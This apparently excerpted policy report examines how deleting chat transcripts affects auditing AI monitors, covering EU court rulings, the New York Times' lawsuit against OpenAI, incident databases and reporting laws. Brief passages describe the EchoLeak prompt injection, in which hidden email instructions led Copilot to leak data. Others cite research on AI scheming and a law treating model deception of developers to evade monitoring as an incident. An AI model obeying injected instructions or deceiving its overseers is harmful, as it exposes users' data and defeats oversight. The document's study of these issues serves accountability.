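| Insert fake cases without telling the analyst | Estimating the error rate after the evidence has gone | Put seeded tests through live traffic and keep the results |
| Hide the first finding from the second analyst | An independent second opinion | Hide the verdict from people who re-read the content |

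The Massachusetts case suggests the further precaution of storing a copy of the test results with someone who has no reason to hide the failures. For an AI company, this could be an outside auditor. The test results contain little or no personal data, so they would be much easier to share than customers' chats.

The first rule is harder to apply to conversations than to bloodstains. A thread from a stained shirt can carry the same DNA as the rest of the stain, so a laboratory can keep the thread and return the shirt. But a fragment of a conversation may leave out the one sentence that explains the rest, so a company has to keep whole conversations and decide whose to keep. Burton's habit helped individual prisoners because she left something in each file, whereas keeping a random 1% of a company's chats would leave 99 out of 100 wrongly flagged customers with nothing to retest.

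### Where the comparison breaks down

The Virginia panel has a few hundred cases to review and the FBI had a few thousand. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Spending ten minutes on each ban would take 1.9 million hours, or roughly a thousand people working full time for a year. Careful human review is realistic only for a sample, or for customers who appeal.

AI models can re-read text far faster than people can repeat laboratory work. When the FBI had reviewed about 500 hair cases, it had covered only a sixth of those it had identified. Anthropic's search for further hacking incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. A DNA test also uses up some of the sample, but a transcript can be re-read without damage, so stored text may become more useful as models improve.

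A second reading by an AI model is weaker evidence than a DNA test, though. DNA testing and blood typing measure different properties of a sample, so a DNA test is unlikely to repeat a blood-typing mistake. AI models often make the same mistakes as each other, so people still need to read some of the conversations.

Privacy is the biggest difference. Forensic evidence comes from investigating a suspected crime, and it mostly concerns suspects, victims and others connected to the case. A monitor reads everybody's conversations, and counting its misses means keeping some that raised no suspicion, as if a laboratory stored blood from people who had merely walked past a crime scene. The Virginia exonerations are a strong argument for keeping the evidence behind an accusation, but they don't justify keeping the conversations of millions of people whom nobody has accused.

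## What do courts do when the records are gone or about to go?

Outside criminal cases, people bring this problem to court in two main ways. Some ask an organisation what it did with their data and learn that it has already deleted the records. Others are suing a company and ask a judge to stop it from deleting evidence. The most useful rulings on records already deleted come from Europe. The largest dispute over stopping deletion is the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, in which judges have ordered the company to hand over more than 100 million ChatGPT conversations.

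### The city that erased its records after a year

In October 2005, a man named Rijkeboer, who had moved away from Rotterdam, asked the city who had received his personal data in the previous two years. He particularly wanted to know who had been given his old address. The city answered only for the most recent year. Dutch law required it to keep records of such disclosures for one year, and its system had automatically erased the older ones. The city kept the data itself, such as names and addresses, for much longer.

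In *Rotterdam v Rijkeboer* (2009), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the right of access to personal data must cover the past, because people who can't find out what happened to their data can't have mistakes corrected or sue for compensation. The Court rejected the argument, made by the city and four governments, that people had a right to see only what an organisation currently held. Each country could limit how long disclosure records were kept, but the limit had to strike a fair balance between the person's interest in checking and the burden of storage. One year was too short when the city kept the main data for much longer, unless keeping the disclosure records for longer would have been an excessive burden. The Court left the Dutch judges to decide whether it would.

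Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer, an adviser to the Court, pointed out that deleting data normally protects people but can also harm them by keeping them from learning how somebody used it.

An AI company with a verdict-only record keeps the result and erases the data behind it, whereas Rotterdam kept the data and erased the record of what it had done with them. The Court's reasoning still partly applies, because a customer who can't find out what a flag was based on will struggle to get it corrected. A regulator could reasonably ask why a company deletes the text after two years if it may hold the score against someone for seven. But a list of recipients is fairly harmless to store, while a stored chat exposes the customer it is supposed to help. Deleting the score sooner would fix the mismatch just as well.

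The Court also said that setting the limit should take into account how long national law gives people to sue. That supports the forensic rule of keeping the chats that led to an account ban for as long as the customer can dispute the ban.

### Who looked at the file?

J.M. worked for a Finnish bank and was also its customer. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. On 29 May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked the bank who had done this, when and why. By then the bank had dismissed him. It explained that its auditors had wanted to know whether J.M. was the same person as a debtor with the same surname, which might have meant a conflict of interest, and that they had ruled this out. It refused to name the employees.

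In *Pankki S* (2023), the European Court of Justice held that J.M. was entitled to know the dates and purposes of the bank's searches of his data, even though they took place before the GDPR applied. He could have the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and only if the bank took the employees' own rights into account. The Court valued the search log because it shows how often and how intensively staff looked at a person's data, which helps that person judge whether the stated reason is true. It counted such logs among the measures an organisation uses to show that it complies with the law.

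Anthropic's log of when its reviewers open stored conversations is similar. If the company still had that log after deleting a conversation, a European user could probably ask when and for what purpose a person had read the conversation. The user might learn, for example, that nobody had read it before the company closed the account.

The ruling also helps people who want to see a flag linked to their account, because the flag is personal data. The Court added that a person may need context to understand data generated from other data. A customer whose copy read "chemical weapons, 0.81" could cite this point to ask for the conversation too, but only while the company still had it.

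### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR gives people extra protection when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask for a person to review the case, and they can give their own view and contest the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December 2023 that these rules apply to a credit agency if the lender draws strongly on its score, because calculating the score is then itself the decision (case C-634/21). The agency, SCHUFA, had argued that it only calculated scores and left the lender to decide about the loan. If the court had accepted this, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the lender couldn't have given one because it wouldn't have known how the agency had reached the score.

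The SCHUFA case could matter for AI because many developers rent their monitors from another company. Suppose a developer's software closes an account whenever a rented monitor returns a score above 0.8. By the court's reasoning, the monitor's provider might have made the decision, if the GDPR treats it as responsible for the data rather than as processing them on the developer's behalf. If that applied to OpenAI, it would owe an explanation of a decision it has no record of, because it keeps nothing from calls to its free monitor. One argument against treating the provider as the decision-maker is that the developer chose the threshold. OpenAI also advises developers not to treat its scores as automatic decisions.

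It is also unclear whether losing a chatbot account is significant enough. A freelance programmer who loses the tool and all the work stored in it has a better case than a student who loses a free account and can open another elsewhere.

### Explaining a result without the input

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that she deserved a better explanation, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough.

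CK went back to court, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the European Court of Justice held that a person in her position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. However complex the calculation, she had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result. If the company wanted to protect trade secrets or other people's data, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much CK could see.

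Checking an explanation takes more evidence than giving one. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted a list of the scores that Dun & Bradstreet had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. CK could have used the list to check whether the rule she was told about produced such results.

Suppose the owner of account 58213, who asked about garden chemicals, lives in Austria and the company closed the account automatically. The company could use a verdict-only record to explain that version 2.3 of its monitor gave one conversation a score of 0.81 for chemical weapons, against a threshold of 0.80. That would accurately describe part of the procedure, but it wouldn't tell the customer which words mattered or whether leaving out "chemicals" would have made a difference. A general description of the monitor wouldn't fill this gap. The German privacy blog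 datenschutz notizen reads the ruling to mean that abstract explanations are not enough and the information must relate to the individual case.

The company could avoid the problem by writing the explanation while it still has the text. A note such as "flagged because the user asked which chemicals are dangerous together" would tell the customer what to dispute, although it would also preserve part of the conversation. If the customer has a copy, the company could run the old monitor on that copy and on slightly altered versions, provided it still has the monitor and trusts that the copy is complete.

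The judgment in CK's case doesn't deal with deleted inputs, so it is unclear what a court would do if neither option were available. A court couldn't sensibly order a company to explain something nobody can reconstruct, but it might find that the company had breached its duty to explain, or that it could no longer rely on the flag. A company that had deleted the text on schedule could reply that data protection law required the deletion. That reply would be stronger if the company had told the customer about the flag before the deletion date.

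### Who has to prove that the flag was right?

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU applied the GDPR's accountability principle, Article 5(2), to a compensation claim against Bulgaria's tax agency, from which hackers had stolen data on millions of people (case C-340/21). The Court held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate, and that the claimants didn't have to prove otherwise. It added that the theft alone did not show that the measures were inadequate.

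By analogy, a company that uses an old flag against a customer would have to show that it took reasonable steps to make sure the flag was accurate. Its deletion schedule could prove that it had respected storage limitation but would not be evidence of accuracy. Accuracy tests of that version of the monitor, especially tests in the same category, could show that the company had been careful, but not that this flag was right.

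A missing conversation also doesn't prove the flag was wrong, just as the theft in Bulgaria didn't prove the agency's security was poor. Even a customer who wins the accuracy claim gets compensation only for damage the breach caused. Somebody who used the account for fun will have a harder time showing such damage than somebody who lost a client.

### Legal holds in the United States

American law instead aims to prevent the deletion. Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the evidence relevant to it. Companies normally do this through a legal hold, an instruction to staff and engineers to suspend deletion. If electronic evidence disappears anyway, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a judge should consider. The table applies the rule to a customer who sues over a closed account.

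| What the judge considers | How it might apply |
|---|---|
| Should the company have preserved the chat? | Only from the point when it could expect a lawsuit, such as the arrival of a lawyer's letter |
| Did it lose the chat because it failed to take reasonable steps? | Yes, if the letter came on day 10 and nobody stopped the automatic deletion on day 30 |
| Can other evidence replace the chat? | Yes, if the customer saved a full copy, and in that case the rule provides no remedy |
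| Did the loss harm the customer's case? | If so, the judge may take steps to repair the harm, but no more than necessary |
| Did the company intend to deprive the customer of the evidence? | If so, the judge may presume that the chat would have hurt the company, tell the jury to presume it, or decide the case against the company |

This rule gives a judge more discretion than the bad-faith rule for lost evidence in criminal cases, because a company can also face consequences for carelessness. The harshest measures still require proof of intent. A company that deleted the chat on day 30 and received the first complaint on day 40 probably did nothing wrong under this rule.

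### The order to save deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other news organisations followed. They accuse OpenAI of copying millions of articles to train its models and want to know how often ChatGPT repeats those articles to users. The best evidence for this is the record of ChatGPT's answers, which the court calls output logs. OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, partly because users had deleted their chats.

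The news organisations raised this with the court in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes about evidence in the case, at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations" around the world.

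Nearly four months later, OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would preserve these chats voluntarily, and the news organisations had submitted figures suggesting that it was deleting a lot of them. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered the company, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete. According to Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order covered temporary chats and the answers that paying customers received through the API, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

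OpenAI objected that the order forced it to abandon long-standing privacy norms. Within days, Wang refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. District Judge Sidney Stein, who supervises the case, also rejected the objection, pointing out that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings (*NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*).

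The order put OpenAI in a difficult position in Europe. An American court order doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so OpenAI would probably have had to rely on the exception for legal claims. It is doubtful whether that exception covers the chats of people with no connection to the lawsuit.

In the autumn the two sides agreed to end the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from saving newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the news organisations had named. Its general duty to preserve evidence under Rule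 37(e) did not change.

### Twenty million conversations

The news organisations also wanted to read some of the logs that OpenAI had kept. OpenAI says they initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, about 0.5% of its logs, and they accepted. In October 2025 it proposed instead to search the sample for the plaintiffs' articles and hand over only the conversations that matched.

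Wang rejected this in November. As the National Law Review explains, she considered the other conversations relevant to OpenAI's defence of "fair use", an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he also rejected the argument that handing over the logs would invade users' privacy.

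OpenAI's search would have put the plaintiffs in the position of someone auditing an AI monitor with only the records that the monitor flagged. They would have received the matches, but no other records with which to check the search or see what else people used ChatGPT for. With the full sample, they could look for copied passages that a keyword search would miss.

The law firm Anderson Kill notes, however, that the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and those of business customers on the Enterprise plan. The sample therefore excludes the conversations that Wang had ordered OpenAI to keep instead of deleting.

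On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million, after removing details that could identify users. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her as finding that OpenAI's witness on these matters had not been properly prepared for questioning. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the 88 million logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. They are valuable because later logs can't show what the model did without the filter. Anyone investigating an AI monitor after an upgrade will likewise want the conversations from before the upgrade, which are the first due for deletion.

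### The request for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the news organisations filed a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that the company deleted billions of conversations, or compressed them so that they could not be searched, and that it kept deleting after Wang's order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also accuse it of replacing millions of the logs they had requested for the sample and of removing so much from the rest that they became "unusable". The motion follows at least fourteen earlier motions and eleven hearings.

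Stored logs are of little use to an examiner who can't search them, and much of the argument is about whether OpenAI could search its own. In May 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had no way to search a large set of output logs for particular content and would need to build one. The News Plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's witness admitted the opposite in April 2026, but what he said is blacked out in the public version of the motion.

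In an earlier filing quoted in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, the plaintiffs said that roughly a third of all user conversations were lost in the month after the Times sued. They suspect that these were the most incriminating ones, because people who use ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall have a reason to delete the chat. If so, even a huge sample of the surviving chats would understate how often ChatGPT copied articles. Suppose users had 3 million conversations and 1 million were deleted. If 2,000 of the remaining 2 million contain a copied article, the rate among the surviving chats is 0.1%. But if another 10,000 were among the deleted chats, the true rate was 0.4%.

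The News Plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. This would fit the problem well, because OpenAI couldn't use a sample that it may have made incomplete as evidence that copying is rare. They also want a finding that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying, and an instruction telling the jury that this finding is binding. That request goes much further, since nobody can know what the missing conversations contained. Under Rule 37(e), a judge could presume what they contained only after finding that OpenAI meant to deprive the plaintiffs of the evidence. The plaintiffs argue that it did, and they also rely on Rule 37(b), which deals with breaking court orders.

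These are one side's accusations, and OpenAI did not immediately respond when O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported the motion for the Associated Press in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. On its website, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI calls the demands for chats an invasion of its users' privacy and says it complied with the order to produce the 20 million. It denies an earlier claim that it destroyed data, and accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models. The page lists filings up to 30 October 2026 and mentions no ruling on the sanctions motion, but OpenAI chooses what appears there. The court dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims in August, and the main dispute over fair use continues.

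### Why did the company delete it?

Deletion can become evidence. Authors who are suing OpenAI in the same litigation want to know why it deleted data that came from LibGen, a library of pirated books. In November 2025 Wang ordered the company to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), she thought the messages would probably help show whether OpenAI had infringed copyright wilfully, which can increase the damages.

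OpenAI has made the same kind of accusation against Elon Musk's company xAI, a competitor that is suing it for allegedly obstructing competition. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that xAI told employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete messages while it was planning to sue. In its filing of 2 February, OpenAI (2026) asked for remedies including an order against further destruction.

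An AI company can answer such suspicions fairly convincingly if it deleted the records under a written schedule that it adopted years earlier and follows for every customer. Shortening the retention window a week after engineers discover a fault in the monitor would look much worse, even if the company had a good privacy reason. The company would be wise to write that reason down when it makes the change.

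Regulators can also order a company to preserve records. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered the social network X to keep its internal documents and data about the chatbot Grok until the end of the year, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people. The Commission hadn't yet decided whether X had broken the law. An order like this can come sooner than one in a private lawsuit, because nobody has to sue first.

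### What a hold cannot bring back

Wang's order applied only to future deletions. It came more than sixteen months after the Times sued, and OpenAI couldn't recover what it had erased in the meantime. A hold that started on the day of the lawsuit would have saved more, but not the conversations users had deleted earlier in 2023.

The gap is wider for faults that nobody has noticed. Anthropic overlooked one of its hacking incidents for about seven months, and a 30-day limit would have deleted the transcript long before anyone noticed the incident. Nobody could have expected a lawsuit within those 30 days, so nobody would have had a duty to stop the deletion, and Rule 37(e) would provide no remedy. Holds work for disputes that people already know about, which excludes violations that a monitor misses.

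When customers store their own conversations, as a bank might under a system such as Private Safety Processing, a preservation order against OpenAI wouldn't necessarily bind them. The person suing would have to find out which customers held relevant conversations and demand that each preserve them, probably before knowing what the conversations contain.

### Whatever a company keeps, a litigant can demand

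Privacy advocates see the OpenAI case as a warning about what happens to stored conversations. Judges have ordered the company to produce 108 million of them, although the people who wrote them are not accused of anything and are not parties to the lawsuit. Some users who deleted their chats in the summer of 2025 could not make the company actually erase them. OpenAI says Anthropic agreed to produce five million of its own users' conversations in another case.

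An archive that a company builds to audit its monitor would be exposed in the same way. The company might promise its users that only a few reviewers will see the sample, but that promise wouldn't bind a judge. A newspaper looking for copied articles could request the sample, and so could an employer who wants to know what a former employee revealed, or a husband who wants to know what his wife told a chatbot about their marriage.

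Courts do limit the harm to users' privacy. OpenAI removed identifying details from the 20 million conversations before handing them over, and the plaintiffs' experts read them under strict access controls. But software doesn't always detect the ways people reveal who they are, and the more a company removes, the less useful the evidence becomes. OpenAI regards its redactions as protection for users, while the News Plaintiffs say the redactions ruined the logs.

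AI companies also have reasons of their own to favour deletion. Short retention protects users, but it also protects the company by removing logs that could be used to prove that a chatbot copied articles or that a monitor failed for a year. When a company cites its users' privacy, a judge or regulator should ask whether it was equally strict before anyone threatened to sue. The privacy argument may still be right, because a user whose deleted chat ends up with a newspaper's lawyers loses privacy whatever the company's motives.

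Deleting only the content doesn't remove the risk either, because a litigant can still demand the verdicts. In a custody dispute, for example, a lawyer could produce a log entry linking a parent's account to chemical weapons with a score of 0.81. The parent couldn't show that the conversation was about garden chemicals, because it would have been deleted.

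## What do public databases of incidents and decisions preserve?

Several organisations keep public databases of reported harm involving AI, and the European Union publishes the reasons that online platforms give for removing posts and suspending accounts. Anyone can read these records without a court order, so an examiner whose company has deleted the content that a verdict was based on might look there for some of the missing evidence.

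### How incident databases collect entries

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on news articles and public submissions. Its editors give each event a number, a title and a short description, attach the articles about it, and name the companies that developed and deployed the system. They also classify incidents, for example by sector and type of harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, ending with incident 1618. The database's *Chatbot developers* page already lists incident 1783.

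The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which contained about 18,935 entries in November 2026. Software gathers the entries from news around the world, and an AI model writes each summary and explains why the event qualifies. Each entry has fields for the date, country, industry, people affected, type of harm and the system's degree of autonomy. The entries include hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, so the total is not a count of harms. One recent entry is a forecast that AI may eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years.

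A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also links each incident to its published source. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 9,705 news articles from the three collections to study how organisations respond to AI failures. The paper warns that these articles are not a complete record of the repairs companies make privately.

### One entry: the Discord bans

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* concerns a monitor that went wrong. In July 2026, news spread that the chat platform Discord had banned more than 8,000 users over harmless pictures. The table shows how much the database's description would help someone investigating the monitor.

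| Question | Answer in the description |
|---|---|
| Who developed and ran the monitor? | Discord |
| What did it wrongly flag? | Grids, spreadsheets, chessboards and game images |
| Why did users lose their accounts? | According to Discord, a bug turned temporary upload restrictions into bans and stopped the system from automatically restoring accounts that had been cleared |
| What happened to the users? | Discord reinstated them |
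| Which version and threshold did the monitor use? | No answer |
| How many pictures did it check, and how many of its flags were right? | No answer |
| How many real violations did it miss? | No answer |

The description names the kinds of pictures but doesn't include them, so nobody could use it to rerun the monitor on the same input.

The OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) describes the fault differently. According to its AI-generated summary, the flags bypassed human review, but the AI Incident Database mentions accounts that had been cleared, which suggests some kind of review took place. Discord needed to add a check if nobody reviewed the flags, but if reviewers did clear the accounts, the check worked and other software ignored the result. An investigator would need Discord's own logs to find out which description is right.

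The number of mistaken bans is also weak evidence of the monitor's accuracy. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* calls 8,000 a very small number compared with Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, but most of those users may never have uploaded a picture that resembled a chessboard. The 8,000 mistakes would be about 80% of the monitor's bans if it led to 10,000 in the same period, but about 1% if it led to 800,000.

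According to Windows Central, the controversy began when a user posted about the fault. People have no reason to complain when a monitor misses their violations, so missed violations are less likely to reach a journalist or a database.

### Faults that never get an entry

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it has to exist and survive, and reach someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, one in 64 would get an entry.

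Deletion matters at the third filter because if a company erases a transcript before anyone notices what an agent did, there may be nothing left to report. Public databases often depend on companies' own records, so they can't replace them. For example, the public learned of the hacking incidents at Anthropic because the company had kept the transcripts and published what it found.

Relying on the press also distorts which incidents the databases include. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined harm to children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looked for cases of AI systems secretly pursuing goals their users didn't want. It argues that many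 of these cases are unlikely to get newspaper coverage because they are technical and cause no deaths. Reports can also take months to reach a database.

The number of entries in a database can't show whether AI failures are becoming more common. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, then searched earlier local coverage and added a group of older incidents. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. The same batch of entries includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, in which police allegedly relied on facial recognition.

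### What an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator would need to explain why an AI agent caused harm. It divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, contextual factors include its task, tools and sources of information, and cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the tools the agent used. The AIID and the OECD's monitor contain none of the key items.

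EchoLeak was a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public notices describe the attack but not why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have treated them as the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the prompts that passed between Copilot's components, its outputs and any written reasoning. A history of changes to Copilot's defences would help the investigator judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

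Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers store complete logs by default for an initial period, and extend that period if an investigation is needed. The logs would cover the model and the software around it, including classifiers, with times, versions and anonymised user and session identifiers. They also propose that companies keep records of what happened inside the agent's tools, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, and investigators could request fuller ones. Reports that refer to a public web page would link to an archived copy from the time of the incident. Archived copies would also help the incident databases, since news articles can change or disappear.

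Extending the storage period has the same weakness as a legal hold, because someone has to notice the incident before the first period ends. Ezell and colleagues partly address this by suggesting longer storage from the start where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's accounts or reads material about weapons. This would also be easier to defend under the GDPR than keeping everything.

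They accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, so they propose restricting which customers can have it. This could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse, but it would do less about accidents, because an agent can malfunction even at a carefully vetted bank.

The paper also compares who could run such investigations. Public databases can combine incidents from many companies but have no logs. Companies have the logs but little incentive to share what they find. Governments could require every company to provide evidence, but regulators may lack the expertise to analyse it.

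### What companies must report to authorities

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the EU AI Act's rule on serious incidents. The provider of a high-risk system must report one to the national authority as soon as it has established that the system caused it or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for the most widespread breaches of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

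The provider must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, if a monitor were part of a high-risk recruitment tool, the provider couldn't replace version 2.3 with version 2.4 after a serious incident without telling the authorities, leaving them only the new version to examine.

This rule protects the system but not necessarily the evidence of what it did. Article 73 sets no storage period for inputs and outputs and doesn't mention automatic deletion. A log is more naturally a product of the system than a part of it, though one could argue that erasing a log alters the system. The AI Act's separate logging duties may preserve some of this evidence once they start. National authorities have to pass the reports on to the European Commission, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone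 to publish them.

It is also doubtful that Article 73 has any practical effect yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But section 1 sets out which systems count as high-risk, and until those rules apply, companies may have no systems to report on. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template to help providers prepare.

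A different rule covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A draft of the accompanying code of practice, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, called for companies to describe the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A company that had deleted the transcript might be able to reconstruct very little. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office will also receive incident reports on systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

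California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as a critical safety incident if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. The law doesn't require the developer to keep the transcript of the incident, which an investigator would want. Its five-year storage rule covers only what developers redact from the safety documents they must publish. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the public gets an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

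New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The 72-hour deadline makes it more likely that the relevant content still exists when the authorities hear of an incident, but it doesn't help if the company takes seven months to notice the incident.

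Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a developer deletes unflagged business content after 30 days, a yearly auditor can sample at most the last month of it. For the other eleven months, the auditor would have to rely on flagged content, verdicts and the results of old accuracy tests.

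### More than a billion verdicts without the posts

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has created a verdict-only record far larger than any incident database. When a platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons. It must also send a statement to a public database run by the European Commission "without undue delay", as *Automated Transparency* (2024) notes.

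*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covers the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024. Eight social media platforms submitted 353 million statements in that period, 23.8% of the total. The database therefore received about 1.5 billion statements, or roughly 170 a second.

Each statement can have up to 35 fields, including the platform, the type of content, the legal or contractual ground, the facts behind the decision, the restriction, the countries where it applies, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. The platform also chooses one of 17 broad categories, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026). The statement does not include the post itself, and platforms must leave out personal data. An identifier links the statement to the platform's records, but it is no use to outsiders, or to anyone once the platform has deleted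 the post.

Researchers can use the database to compare how often platforms remove posts in each category, how much they rely on automation, and how long they take to act. They can also compare the statements with the reports that the largest platforms publish every six months. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that these reports must include the error rate of automated moderation. If a platform recorded 10 million automated removals and reported that 5% of such decisions were wrong, a researcher could estimate 500,000 wrongful removals. But that estimate would depend on the platform's own test of its accuracy, and it wouldn't show which posts were wrongly removed.

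The database contains only decisions to restrict something, so, as with flagged-only retention, researchers can't calculate the sensitivity of a platform's moderation.

### How much a statement of reasons explains

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, asked what a record must contain so that a later reader can explain a decision, know its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes drew up ten questions and compared them with the database's fields. The fields fully cover four, including who decided and under which rule. They partly cover two and leave out the other four: why the matter was in doubt, what the decision depends on, whether anyone can repeat the reasoning, and how to challenge the result. (The law does require the statement sent to the user to explain how to appeal.)

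Brandes then examined 25 real statements, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. One platform had written only "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts. Another said its team didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would work. In the most informative statement, the platform said it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension did not use, a claim that someone with a copy of the extension could check.

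The sample was small, 23 of the statements came from a single day, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the coding. The results therefore can't show how common empty explanations are across the database. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* cites earlier research with a similar result, in which most submissions mentioned only a violation of the platform's terms.

Brandes also wrote artificial records to find out which errors a reader or an automatic check could detect. In one, Brandes changed a dissenting vote into agreement and described the decision as unanimous. The false record passed every automatic check, and an examiner could have discovered the change only by comparing the record with the separate log of the votes.

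Another record involved a rule for flagging changes to clinical trials made after the trial had started. The system had mistakenly flagged an earlier change. Because the record included the rule and the dates of the change and the trial's start, a reader could see that the decision was wrong. A reader could find some mistakes in a monitor's log in the same way if the log contained the facts the monitor relied on and those facts were accurate.

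### Deciding disputes without the content

The DSA also lets users take disputes to independent bodies, which regularly have to deal with missing content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how one such body handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. The centre asks the platform for the content and compares it with the platform's rules. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, without judging the content.

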